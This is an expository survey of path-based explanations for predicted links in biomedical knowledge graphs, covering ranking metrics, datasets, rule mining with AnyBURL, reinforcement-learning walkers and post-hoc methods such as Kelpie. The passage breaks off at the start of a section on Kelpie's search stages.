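# Path explanations for predicted links in knowledge graphs, and what makes them scientifically useful

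## Knowledge graphs, predicted links and paths

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network. Its nodes stand for things, such as drugs, proteins and diseases, and its links stand for relations between them, such as "treats" or "inhibits". *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the modern use of the term to 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Banks, online shops and social networks have since built their own. Scientists use them too, especially in biomedicine, where relevant facts are scattered across dozens of databases.

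Most knowledge graphs are incomplete. Link prediction, also called knowledge graph completion, is the task of scoring how plausible absent facts are. For instance, a program might propose that an existing drug treats a disease when the graph records no treatment link between them. Anyone deciding whether to act on that proposal will want a reason. One kind of reason is a path, a chain of recorded facts that leads from the drug to the disease. The path may explain why the drug would treat the disease, or only why the model predicted that it does.

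### Triples and ontologies

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, written (subject, relation, object), such as (insulin, treats, diabetes). The subject and object are entities. Formally, a graph consists of a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of triples built from the two. Order matters because reversing the example to (diabetes, treats, insulin) makes it false. Researchers often call the subject the "head", the object the "tail" and a link an "edge".

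Triples work well for simple statements but are poorly suited to general ones. Hogan and colleagues point out that "Santiago is the capital of Chile" fits into one triple, while "all capitals are cities" does not. General statements belong in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines classes of things and the logical constraints between them. Given both statements, a program can infer that Santiago is a city even if nobody entered that fact. A medical ontology might place renal cancer under cancer, so that whatever holds of all cancers also holds of renal cancer.

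### Drug repurposing as link prediction

Most research on path explanations concerns drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. The appeal of repurposing is largely economic. In *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing*, Perdomo-Quinteiro and Belmonte-Hernández (2024) put the average cost of a new drug at about $1.3 billion, including the cost of failures, and the failure rate above 90%. An existing drug has usually already undergone safety testing. Sildenafil, for example, was first intended for high blood pressure and was later sold as Viagra to treat erectile dysfunction.

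In a knowledge graph, a drug repurposing idea is written as a triple, (drug, treats, disease). A hypothesis is a predicted triple that someone wants to explain or check. The running example here is (sunitinib, treats, renal cancer), which *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita, 2025) uses to discuss what makes an explanation scientific. Doctors already prescribe sunitinib for kidney cancer, so the hypothesis is true. This makes it a convenient test case, because we can remove the link from the graph and see whether a model recovers it.

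Many link predictors are embedding models. An embedding model gives each entity and each relation a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a triple's score from the three vectors. In TransE, one of the simplest, a relation acts as a shift in space. The subject's vector plus the relation's vector should land close to the object's vector, and the score is the distance by which it misses, with a minus sign:

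score(s, r, o) = −‖**s** + **r** − **o**‖

Suppose sunitinib has the two-dimensional vector (1, 2) and "treats" has (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3). If renal cancer has the vector (4, 3), the triple (sunitinib, treats, renal cancer) scores 0, the highest possible value. If asthma has the vector (0, 0), its distance from the sum is 5, so (sunitinib, treats, asthma) scores −5. Real models use far more dimensions. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them until true triples score higher than corrupted copies in which another entity replaces the subject or the object.

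A graph neural network instead builds each entity's vector by repeatedly combining information from the entity's neighbours. After one round, the vector for sunitinib reflects the proteins the drug binds and the side effects it causes. After two rounds, it also reflects the entities linked to those proteins and side effects. A scoring function then uses the finished vectors to compute a score for the triple. Either kind of model gives the user only a number, with no indication of which facts produced it.

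### How a prediction gets its rank

A raw score of −5 means little by itself, so researchers look at ranks. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Researchers take a test triple, which is a true triple left out of the training data, such as (sunitinib, treats, renal cancer). They hide its object and put every entity in the empty place, which gives candidates such as (sunitinib, treats, asthma) and (sunitinib, treats, migraine). The model scores all the candidates and sorts them from highest to lowest, and the position of renal cancer is its rank. Researchers then repeat the procedure with the subject hidden, so that the model scores every entity as a treatment for renal cancer.

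Some competitors are also correct answers. Sunitinib, for example, also treats a tumour of the digestive tract, and a model should not be penalised for ranking that tumour above renal cancer. Most evaluations therefore report filtered ranks, which leave out other answers that the dataset already records as true. Evaluations also need a rule for ties, and *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) lists five such rules. Under the most generous rule, the right answer takes the best position in its tied group, so a model that gave every entity the same score would appear to rank every right answer first.

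Two averages then summarise the ranks. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank. Hits@k is the share of correct answers ranked k or better. For three test triples with ranks 1, 2 and 10, the calculation is as follows.

| Test triple | Rank | 1 / rank | Rank 1? | Rank 3 or better? | Rank 10 or better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
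| C | 10 | 0.1 | no | no | yes |
| Result | | MRR = 1.6 / 3 ≈ 0.53 | Hits@1 ≈ 0.33 | Hits@3 ≈ 0.67 | Hits@10 = 1 |

MRR depends mostly on results at the top of the list. If triple C fell from rank 10 to rank 1,000, the MRR would drop only from 0.53 to 0.50, whereas the plain average of the ranks would rise from about 4 to 334. Hits@10 would fall to 0.67, just as it would if C slipped only one place, to rank 11.

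Hoyt and colleagues stress that scores from different graphs are hard to compare, because the difficulty depends on the number of candidates. Two of the graphs that researchers use most contain 137 and 17,080 diseases. A model that ranked the diseases at random would put the right one in its top ten about 7% of the time in the first graph and about 0.06% of the time in the second.

### The datasets

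Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues assembled Hetionet, the smaller of the two graphs, from 29 public resources (*Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, 2017). It holds 47,031 entities of 11 types and about 2.25 million links of 24 types. The entities include 1,552 drug compounds, 137 diseases, genes, side effects, symptoms and drug classes. Only 755 links connect a compound to a disease it treats, out of more than 200,000 possible pairs. A separate relation, "palliates", covers drugs that relieve symptoms without changing the disease.

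PrimeKG is larger and centres on diseases. In *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) combined 20 sources into a graph of 129,375 entities and about 4.05 million links. It covers 17,080 diseases, many of them rare. It distinguishes three relations between a drug and a disease: indication (the drug is a recognised treatment), contraindication (patients with the disease should avoid it) and off-label use.

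OREGANO is distinctive for including natural compounds, such as those in herbal remedies. *The OREGANO knowledge graph for computational drug repurposing* (Boudin, Diallo and colleagues, 2023) reports 88,937 entities and 824,231 links. Nunes and colleagues, who use the graph as a benchmark, count more than 98,000 entities. Boudin and colleagues tested six embedding models on the graph. The best, ComplEx, reached an MRR of 0.26 and a Hits@10 of 0.42, while TransE had an MRR of only 0.035.

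The Multiscale Interactome has narrower content. In *Identification of disease treatment mechanisms through the multiscale interactome*, Ruiz, Zitnik and Leskovec (2021) linked 1,661 drugs to the proteins they target and 840 diseases to the proteins they disrupt. The network connects the drugs and diseases through 17,660 human proteins, which interact with one another, and 9,798 biological functions, arranged from specific processes to broad ones. It contains no treatment links. Ruiz and colleagues kept nearly 6,000 approved drug–disease pairs out of the network to check predictions against.

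Unlike these four graphs, DrugMechDB is a collection of drug mechanisms that human curators wrote as paths, for researchers to compare with a program's explanations. *DrugMechDB* (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues, 2023) describes 5,666 paths for 4,583 pairings of a drug with a disease it treats. The curators worked mainly from descriptions of drug action in reference databases and left out primary experimental papers, to keep to well-established knowledge. Under their guidelines, they had to put the steps in order of cause and effect and drop details that added little to an understanding of the drug's action. Where a drug acts on several targets at once, the path branches.

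### Paths and path types

A path is a chain of triples, each starting where the last one ended, that joins the subject of a hypothesis to its object. Nunes and colleagues also require that no entity occurs twice, which rules out loops. Many graphs store an inverse for each relation, such as "caused by" for "causes", so that a program can also follow links backwards.

The small graph below is a simplified illustration and not an extract from any of the datasets. It has eight entities and nine triples, and the triple (sunitinib, treats, renal cancer) is missing from it. Three paths join the drug to the disease:

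- The protein path: sunitinib → *inhibits* → VEGFR2 → *participates in* → angiogenesis → *contributes to* → renal cancer.
- The class path: sunitinib → *is a* → antineoplastic agent → *treats* → cancer → *is a superclass of* → renal cancer.
- The side-effect path: sunitinib → *causes* → hypertension → *caused by* → sorafenib → *treats* → renal cancer.

VEGFR2 is a receptor protein that prompts blood vessels to grow. Angiogenesis is the growth of new blood vessels, which many tumours depend on. An antineoplastic agent is a cancer drug, hypertension is high blood pressure, and sorafenib is another drug for kidney cancer.

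A path type, often called a metapath in the literature, is the sequence of entity types and relations in a path, without the names of the particular entities. The protein path has the type Drug–inhibits–Protein–participates in–Process–contributes to–Disease, and any other drug, protein, process and disease linked in the same way would form another path of that type. A very large number of paths can therefore be grouped into a short list of types. Himmelstein and colleagues examined all 1,206 types in Hetionet that connect a compound to a disease through two to four links.

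All three paths in the illustration resemble paths in published work. DrugMechDB contains many chains like the protein path, and its ten most frequent kinds of link include drug to protein, protein to biological process, and process to disease. The class path is taken almost word for word from Nunes and colleagues. The side-effect path follows a type that Himmelstein and colleagues use as one input to their predictions. They reason that a compound may treat a disease if it shares side effects with compounds that already do.

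### What a missing link means

The illustration contains no statement that sunitinib treats renal cancer, and none that it doesn't. There are two conventions for interpreting a missing link. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) illustrates them with a graph that has no link from the actor Leonard Nimoy to the film *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world assumption, the missing link means that Nimoy was not in the film, while under the open-world assumption, it means only that he may or may not have been.

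The open-world reading suits most real graphs because their builders usually record only what they know to be true. They leave out a link if the fact is false, if it is uncertain, or if nobody has looked into it, and these cases look the same in the graph.

Standard evaluation nevertheless counts every unrecorded answer as wrong, which can greatly distort the results. In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) asked a trained model which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test set listed two answers, swimming and sailing, and the model ranked both fifth, for an MRR of 20%. The four sports ranked above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also at the Games but were missing from the graph. When Yang and colleagues added the missing answers they had found among the model's first 30 predictions, the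 MRR for this question rose to 82%.

Even a perfect model would have a lower MRR on an incomplete graph, because true answers missing from the graph would push the recorded ones down the list. If every question had ten true answers and the graph lacked half of them, the model would average an MRR of only about 0.43, according to Yang and colleagues' approximation.

Gaps in the graph affect paths as well as predictions. Deleting the triple (VEGFR2, participates in, angiogenesis) from the illustration removes the protein path, though nothing about the drug or the tumour has changed. Some gaps cover whole kinds of fact. According to *CellAwareGNN*, a paper on predicting drug indications, current biomedical graphs generally lack detail about particular cell types. Under the open-world assumption, a triple missing from the graph is unknown, not false, and this applies to the links that would make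 up an explanation as well as to the hypothesis.

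## Predictors that reason by rules or by walking the graph

An embedding model returns a score without reasons. Other link predictors work directly on the triples, so their predictions come with the rule or path that led to them. Some mine the graph for general if-then rules and apply them to new cases. Others train an agent to walk from a drug to a disease, one link at a time. The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2021, and later work builds on them.

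### Turning paths into rules

A rule states that entities joined by a given pattern of relations also stand in the predicted relation. Replacing the entities of the side-effect path with variables gives an example:

treats(X, Y) ← causes(X, A), causes(B, A), treats(B, Y)

The arrow means "if", so the rule is that drug X treats disease Y if X and drug B both cause side effect A and B treats Y. The part before the arrow is the rule's head, and the part after it is the body. Such a rule describes a tendency and will have exceptions.

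*Anytime Bottom-Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues, 2019) introduced AnyBURL, which finds rules by sampling particular paths and generalising them (hence "bottom-up"). A user can stop it at any moment and keep the rules found so far (hence "anytime").

Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*. The program picks a known triple of the relation it should predict, such as (sorafenib, treats, renal cancer), and walks a few random steps through the graph from one end. Suppose the graph records that sorafenib, like sunitinib, inhibits VEGFR2. A walk could then run from sorafenib through VEGFR2 and angiogenesis to renal cancer, the other end of the known triple. Putting variables in place of the four entities yields a rule:

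treats(X, Y) ← inhibits(X, A), participates in(A, B), contributes to(B, Y)

With sunitinib as X, this rule leads to renal cancer. A purely random walk rarely ends at the right entity, so at the last step AnyBURL checks for a link that would close the path and takes it if there is one.

Walks that end elsewhere can also produce rules. If the walk from sorafenib stops at VEGFR2, AnyBURL can keep the names of the protein and the disease and build a narrower rule, treats(X, renal cancer) ← inhibits(X, VEGFR2). Narrow rules overlap with general ones, but Meilicke and colleagues use an example about languages to show why both are useful. The general rule is that people speak the official language of the country they live in, and the narrow rule is that people who live in France speak French. The narrow rule still works if the graph lacks France's official language, and its reliability reflects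 France alone, not an average over all countries.

AnyBURL requires different variables in a rule to stand for different entities. Without this requirement, X and B in the side-effect rule above could both be sorafenib, and the rule would derive (sorafenib, treats, renal cancer) from that same triple. Circular cases like this are always correct, so they would make the rule look more accurate than it is on new drugs.

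### Confidence and unrecorded treatments

Each rule receives a confidence, the share of its predictions that the graph already records as true:

confidence = predicted pairs that the graph records ÷ all predicted pairs

Suppose the body of the side-effect rule holds for 200 drug–disease pairs, and 30 of them are known treatments. The rule's confidence is then 30/200 = 0.15. On large graphs, AnyBURL estimates this ratio from a sample. In *Anytime bottom-up rule learning for large-scale knowledge graph completion*, Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2023) warn that careless sampling can distort the estimate. If the search reaches a heavily linked entity such as "female", the sample for a rule about people in general may include only women.

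Under the open-world assumption, the other 170 pairs are unknown rather than counter-examples, and some may be real treatments that the graph lacks. *Explainable drug repurposing via path based knowledge graph completion* (Jiménez, Merino and colleagues, 2024) reports one such case. Hetionet has no link between the chemotherapy drug epirubicin and lung cancer, but the drug database DrugBank lists epirubicin as a treatment for it. If 20 of the 170 pairs were real treatments, the rule would be right in 50 cases out of 200, or 25% of the time. The rule's accuracy is therefore at least 0.15, as long as the recorded treatments are correct.

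*Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026), a study of AnyBURL's rule sets, explains an alternative measure meant to separate real counter-examples from gaps in the graph. The measure comes from AMIE, a 2013 rule miner, and assumes that if the graph records at least one object for a subject and relation, it records all of them (the "partial completeness assumption"). A drug with one known use then counts as having no others, while a drug with no recorded use supplies no counter-examples. If 100 of the 200 pairs involved drugs with no recorded use, they would be excluded, and the confidence would be 30/100 = 0.30.

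This assumption suits a relation such as "born in", which usually has only one correct answer per person, but it suits drug repurposing badly, because researchers there want to find a second use for drugs that already have one.

Low confidences can still rank candidates sensibly. If the graph lacked the same proportion of the true treatments each rule predicts, all confidences would fall by the same factor and the order would not change. But records are more complete for some diseases than others, so a rule that mostly predicts treatments for neglected diseases will look less reliable than it is.

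### Combining rules that agree

To answer the query (sunitinib, treats, ?), AnyBURL replaces X with sunitinib in each rule and follows the rule's body through the graph. Every disease it reaches becomes a candidate. Several rules often lead to the same disease, so AnyBURL must turn their confidences into one score.

Suppose a second rule, with a confidence of 0.10, also predicts that sunitinib treats renal cancer. The simplest method takes the maximum and ignores the weaker rule, which gives 0.15. The other common method, noisy-or, treats each rule as a separate chance of being right:

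1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.10) = 1 − 0.765 = 0.235

Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) work out what each method of aggregating rules assumes in *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion*. They treat a rule's confidence as the probability that the rule is true, and a predicted fact as true if at least one of the rules that predict it is true. When two rules predict the same fact, its score therefore depends on how often both rules are true together, which can't be determined from their separate confidences.

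| Method | Assumption | Both true | Only the first | Only the second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-or | The rules are independent | 0.015 | 0.135 | 0.085 | 0.235 |
| Maximum | The rules overlap as much as they can | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |

Taking the maximum means assuming that the second rule is never true without the first and so adds no evidence, while using noisy-or means assuming that its evidence is entirely new. Most real pairs of rules probably lie in between. Betz and colleagues give the example of two rules for predicting where a graduate works. One picks companies in the same place as the graduate's university, and the other picks companies that cooperate with the university. Universities tend to cooperate with their neighbours, so the two rules partly repeat each other. Biomedical rules can overlap in the same way. If inhibiting a certain protein causes a certain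 side effect, a rule about shared proteins and a rule about shared side effects will pick out many of the same drugs.

The choice affects accuracy. Betz and colleagues compared the methods on four general-purpose graphs, using the same AnyBURL rules for each. On YAGO3-10, a graph about people, places and organisations, noisy-or had an MRR of 0.456, while the maximum, with ties broken by the next-strongest rules, had 0.566. On FB15k-237, another graph of general facts, the two were almost level, at 0.333 and 0.331. A compromise, applying noisy-or to only the five strongest rules, scored 0.560 on YAGO3-10 and 0.347 on FB15k-237. Noisy-or over all the rules is less accurate when the program has learned many near-duplicate rules, because it counts the same evidence repeatedly.

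### Millions of rules

A single rule is easy to read, but Eiter and colleagues note that rule learners often produce millions of them, too many for any expert to review. They ran AnyBURL for an hour on each of eight graphs and tested how many of the resulting rules they could discard.

Eiter and colleagues could discard most of their rules. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words, keeping the 1% of rules with the highest support (the number of known triples a rule correctly predicts) lowered the MRR only slightly, from 0.496 to 0.483. On Hetionet, the same cut raised the MRR from 0.28 to 0.33, but they treat this result as exploratory because the test set had only 151 triples.

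Selecting rules by confidence worked much worse. The 1% of Hetionet rules with the highest standard confidence had an MRR of only 0.07, and the top 1% by AMIE's version of confidence had an MRR of 0.16. Eiter and colleagues traced the problem to rules that are very reliable but almost never apply. The top 1% by AMIE's measure could reach the right answer, at any rank, in about a quarter of the Hetionet queries, while the top 1% by support could reach it in all of them. A short, readable list of the most confident rules would therefore poorly represent how the full model makes its predictions.

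### Walking from drug to disease

MINERVA, which Das and colleagues published in 2017, uses reinforcement learning instead of a list of rules. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent makes a series of choices and receives a reward when the outcome is good. Over many attempts, the agent becomes more likely to make the choices that led to rewards.

At each step, the state consists of the agent's current entity, the query and the correct answer, which is hidden from the agent. Its actions are the links out of the current entity. From sunitinib, it could follow "inhibits" to VEGFR2 or "causes" to hypertension. An extra action lets it stay in place, because the number of steps is fixed and it may reach its destination early. The reward is 1 if the walk ends at the correct disease and 0 otherwise.

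The policy is the agent's method of choosing among the actions. In MINERVA it is a neural network that keeps a running summary of the walk so far and gives each available link a probability. Suppose the links of the protein path have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 when the agent comes to them. The whole walk then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. Training samples N walks and adjusts the network to increase this quantity:

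(1/N) × sum over the walks of [reward × log(probability of the walk)]

If the protein path ends at the correct disease, its reward is 1, and the adjustment makes its three choices more probable. A walk that ends at the wrong disease has a reward of 0 and adds nothing to the sum. This makes learning hard because, as Jiménez and colleagues point out, the agent has a great many links to choose from and few paths lead to a correct answer.

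MINERVA's reward depends only on where the walk ends. The protein path and the side-effect path both arrive at renal cancer, so both earn 1, although a pharmacologist would learn more from the first. PoLo, a variant for drug repurposing that first appeared in 2020, changes the reward to take account of the route. It adds a term for how closely the walk resembles path types that experts consider reliable. In simplified form:

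reward = (1 if the walk ends at the correct disease, otherwise 0) + λ × (resemblance to a listed path type)

λ sets how much the route counts. If the list includes the protein path's type, the walk through VEGFR2 would earn a higher reward than the walk through hypertension. The extra term also rewards promising steps more often than the outcome alone does. But PoLo needs experts to supply the list, and the agent has less reason to explore path types they left out. REx, a 2025 method by Nunes and colleagues, keeps MINERVA's basic design but rewards paths through more specific entities.

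### XG4Repo

Jiménez and colleagues combined rule mining with a trained neural model in a system called XG4Repo. AnyBURL supplies a first set of rules to RNNLogic, a 2021 method in which a generator proposes rules for a query and a predictor applies them and scores the diseases they reach. Rules that help the predictor find known treatments receive high scores, and the generator learns to propose more rules like them. The paths may use any relation in the graph, but the system trains only on the "treats" links.

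The researchers tested it on Hetionet, with 598 known treatments for training and 82 for testing. They ran the other methods themselves, except PoLo, whose figures they took from its publication. All paths had at most three links. SAFRAN, one of the compared methods, groups redundant AnyBURL rules before combining them by noisy-or.

| Method | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.359 | 0.244 | 0.622 |
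| PoLo | 0.402 | 0.314 | 0.609 |
| AnyBURL, noisy-or | 0.511 | 0.366 | 0.805 |
| AnyBURL, maximum | 0.520 | 0.390 | 0.817 |
| SAFRAN | 0.563 | 0.439 | 0.793 |
| XG4Repo | 0.612 | 0.488 | 0.890 |

The rule-based methods did better than those that walk the graph, but the order among the rule-based methods is uncertain. XG4Repo's lead over SAFRAN in Hits@1 comes from only four of the 82 test cases, and the confidence intervals for the MRR overlap. MINERVA can also list the same disease more than once, because several of its walks can end there. Its top ten results for epirubicin included epilepsy five times.

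XG4Repo returns the rules behind each prediction with their scores. Its top prediction for epirubicin was breast cancer, a known treatment that the researchers had held back for testing. These were the five highest-scoring rules:

| Score | Path type |
|---|---|
| 1,793 | The drug causes a side effect that another drug also causes, and the other drug treats the disease |
| 1,007 | The drug raises the activity of a gene that is active in a part of the body where the disease occurs |
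| 636 | The drug raises the activity of a gene that regulates another gene, which has a link to the disease |
| 412 | The drug raises the activity of a gene, another drug does the same, and the other drug treats the disease |
| 378 | The drug treats another disease that shares a gene with this one |

The rule with the most weight relies on epirubicin's resemblance to other drugs, and chemotherapy drugs resemble one another in their side effects. The rule therefore has little to do with how epirubicin acts on a tumour. The third rule comes closer to a mechanism. One path of its type runs from epirubicin to the gene EGF, then to the gene BRAF, and then to breast cancer. But the path records only that epirubicin increases EGF's activity and that BRAF has some association with the disease, not whether more EGF would slow the cancer or speed it up.

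The same ambiguity can produce harmful suggestions. Several of the models in the comparison proposed treating osteoporosis with prednisone, an anti-inflammatory steroid that causes the disease. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such errors to relations that are too general, since a link between a drug and a disease-related gene may reflect either benefit or harm.

### Rules that arrive after the prediction

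Some systems show users rules and paths that played no part in the prediction. Islam, Amaya-Ramirez and colleagues (2023) built one to look for COVID-19 drugs, described in *Molecular-evaluated and explainable drug repurposing for COVID-19 using ensemble knowledge graph embedding*. They joined the vectors of three embedding models and trained a neural network on them to judge whether a drug treats a disease. The graph represents COVID-19 by 27 viral proteins, so each prediction pairs a drug with one of these proteins. The network's top 100 candidates included 10 of the 31 drugs on a list of drugs in COVID-19 clinical trials.

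Islam and colleagues generated post-hoc explanations, computed after each prediction by a method separate from the model that made it. They sampled known treatments, collected paths of up to three links between each drug and disease, ranked the paths with the help of the embeddings, and turned the best ones into 662 rules. To explain a prediction, the system looks for paths in the graph that fit any of these rules.

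The main example is fosinopril, a blood-pressure drug that the network linked to the viral protein nsp13. The system found 51 paths between them, and these fit seven rules. Most rules begin with an interaction between fosinopril and another drug, continue to a gene that the other drug regulates, and end with that gene's association with nsp13. Fifteen such drugs lead to one gene, TLE1. These paths show that fosinopril interacts with drugs that affect a relevant gene, which is weaker than showing that fosinopril affects the gene directly.

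Islam and colleagues single out a more direct path. Fosinopril increases the activity of the gene SYNGR3, which the gene TBK1 also regulates, and TBK1 is associated with nsp13. TBK1 helps to control inflammation, so a role in COVID-19 is plausible. But the exact function of SYNGR3 is unclear, and the path reaches TBK1 by following a link backwards. TBK1 acts on SYNGR3, but nothing in the path shows that SYNGR3 or fosinopril acts on TBK1.

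A computer simulation of how molecules fit together suggested another explanation, that fosinopril binds directly to nsp13. None of the 51 paths could show this because the graph contained no such link. Islam and colleagues suggest that both explanations may hold. The simulation gives some support to the prediction but doesn't confirm any of the paths.

Another problem is that the quality measure for these rules ignores how many predictions a rule makes. Islam and colleagues rated each rule by head coverage, the share of all known treatments that it recovers, so a rule can rate well by matching a huge number of pairs indiscriminately. The side-effect rule from the earlier example recovers 30 treatments, which would be 4% of the 755 in Hetionet. If it recovered the same 30 treatments with 20,000 predictions instead of 200, its head coverage would not change, but its confidence would fall from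 0.15 to 0.0015.

Because the two steps are separate, a prediction can also lack an explanation. The network proposed the drug periciazine for another viral protein, nsp14, but the system found no path of three links or fewer that fitted a rule. This cannot happen with AnyBURL, which proposes a disease only when some rule predicts it.

### How far the models explain themselves

Meilicke and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that a rule-based model is "inherently explainable" because a user can trace every prediction to the rule that made it. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt make the same case in a tutorial, *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*. The argument is strong when the model uses the maximum rule confidence as the score. For example, the score of 0.15 for sunitinib and renal cancer is the confidence of one rule, and no other rule affects it unless there is a tie. The explanation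 is faithful, meaning that it shows what produced the score.

Some rules, however, do not describe a path. For sunitinib, the narrow rule treats(X, renal cancer) ← inhibits(X, VEGFR2) rests on a single triple, and no chain of links connects VEGFR2 to renal cancer. At the extreme, a rule has an empty body. Eiter and colleagues note that AnyBURL also learns rules of this kind, which predict the same answer for every query. One might propose hypertension for any drug because many drugs treat it. The prediction is fully traceable, but the rule contains no information about the drug.

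The particular entities on a path may matter less than they seem to. AnyBURL attaches confidence to the rule, so a path through hypertension gets the same score as one through fatigue, or through any other entity that fits the side-effect rule. A reader might still take the shared hypertension as a meaningful clue about the drug.

Under noisy-or, one path may also represent only a small part of the evidence. Suppose that twenty rules, each with a confidence of 0.10, predict the same disease. Their combined score is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, which is higher than the score of a disease predicted by a single rule with a confidence of 0.80. A user who sees only the best path would see a high score supported by one weak rule. An accurate explanation would include all twenty rules and state the assumption that they are independent.

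Neural models that combine paths have the same problem, but it is harder to see. PathCon, from *Relational Message Passing for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Wang, Ren and Leskovec, 2021), turns each type of path between two entities into a vector and takes a weighted sum of the vectors. It then combines the sum with information about the other relations around the two entities. In the paper's example from the Harry Potter novels, Ron Weasley and the owl Hedwig both have the path "lives with" to Harry, but only Hedwig is his pet. The model can tell them apart because Ron is also someone's brother, while someone bought Hedwig. The shared path by itself therefore can't explain why the model predicts "pet of" for Hedwig and not for Ron.

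In MINERVA and PoLo, the path accurately records the agent's route but not the reasons for each step, which lie in the policy network's weights. If the agent goes from sunitinib to VEGFR2, the user can't tell whether the network has learned something general about proteins or only that this link often led to a reward in training.

Neural rule learners appear to solve this by learning rules and their weights together and then printing the rules. However, Betz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tena Cucala and others, which showed that rules extracted from such models may not derive the same facts as the models, and that they predict less accurately. The rules may miss facts that the models predict or derive facts that they don't.

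A made-up example shows how the first kind of failure can arise. Suppose a model adds up the weights of all the rules that fit a pair and predicts a link when the total reaches 0.5. Two rules with weights of 0.3 each fit sunitinib and renal cancer, so the total is 0.6 and the model predicts the link. If the extraction step prints only rules with a weight of at least 0.5, it omits both, and the printed rules can't derive the prediction. If it prints every rule with a weight of at least 0.3, the opposite failure occurs, because the printed rules derive links for pairs that fit only one of the two.

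In this example, taking the maximum instead of the sum would remove the mismatch. The model would then predict a link exactly when at least one rule reached 0.5 by itself, so printing those rules would reproduce all of its predictions. Betz and colleagues suggest a different remedy, separating rule learning from the step that combines the rules. They describe RNNLogic, the core of XG4Repo, as a move in this direction, but note that without added embeddings it predicts less well than purely symbolic methods.

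## Explaining embedding models and graph neural networks: triples, subgraphs and paths

Embedding models and graph neural networks need post-hoc explanations, which can take three forms. For the prediction (sunitinib, treats, renal cancer), an explanation can be a list of the training triples that most affect the score, such as (sunitinib, inhibits, VEGFR2). It can also be a subgraph, meaning any set of links around the drug and the disease, or a path from the drug to the disease.

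The form of explanation depends partly on the model. An embedding model uses the graph only during training, so most methods for explaining it look for influential training triples. A graph neural network takes the graph as input each time it makes a prediction, so researchers can delete or weaken links and see how the score changes. They usually explain these models with subgraphs or paths.

### Necessary and sufficient triples

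Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, give formal definitions of two kinds of triple-based explanation. A necessary explanation is a small set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, most worsens the prediction's rank. If R is the original rank and R′ is the rank after retraining without the set X, the effect of X is:

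Ψ(X) = R′ − R

Suppose removing the triple (sunitinib, inhibits, VEGFR2) moves renal cancer from rank 1 to rank 16, an effect of 15, and removing a second triple as well moves it to rank 31, an effect of 30. Lonardi and colleagues use the same figures to argue that neither explanation is better, because the first is shorter and the second has a larger effect. One explanation is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good in both length and effect, and better in one of them.

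A sufficient explanation is a small set of triples that keeps the prediction in place when the model trains on that set alone. R′ now stands for the rank after training only on X:

Ψ(X) = R − R′

A value of 0 means that the prediction kept its rank, and a value of −20 means that it fell 20 places.

This second definition is hard to apply. An embedding model needs a great many triples to learn useful vectors, and it would learn almost nothing from three. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, introduced a method called Kelpie that replaces the test with an easier one. Kelpie takes other entities for which the model does not make the prediction, copies the candidate triples to them, and checks whether the prediction now appears there too. For sunitinib, it would take other drugs that the model does not rank first as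 treatments for renal cancer, and add triples such as (other drug, inhibits, VEGFR2). The effect is the average improvement:

Ψ(X) = average over the other drugs c of [R(c) − R′(c)]

R(c) is the rank of renal cancer for drug c before the addition, and R′(c) is its rank after it. If renal cancer rises from rank 40 to rank 10 on average, the effect is 30. Lonardi and colleagues point out that Rossi and colleagues used only ten substitute entities, less than 0.1% of those in a graph such as FB15k-237. They add that using more would make the result more robust.

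The substitute test also changes what an explanation can contain. Lonardi and colleagues illustrate this with the prediction (Paris, city in, Europe) and a graph that holds a path of three triples:

Paris → *located in* → Île-de-France → *located in* → France → *located in* → Europe

All three triples together are a sufficient explanation in the original sense. But Kelpie's test replaces Paris with another city, such as Los Angeles, and only the first triple mentions Paris, so the method can return only (Paris, located in, Île-de-France). The other two triples stay in the training data and can still support the prediction without appearing in the explanation.

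The protein path for sunitinib would shrink in the same way. The explanation would contain the triple about VEGFR2 but not the links from VEGFR2 to angiogenesis and from angiogenesis to the tumour. A reader would learn which protein the prediction depends on, but not how that protein is connected to the disease.

Lonardi and colleagues also define latent explanations, which consist of plausible triples that the graph lacks. For instance, adding (France, neighbour of, Germany) and (France, neighbour of, Italy) could raise the score of (France, located in, Europe). Such explanations suit incomplete graphs because they show which unrecorded facts would strengthen a prediction if true, though someone still has to check those facts.

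### How Kelpie finds them

Testing every possible set of triples by full retraining would take far too long, so Kelpie narrows the search in three stages.

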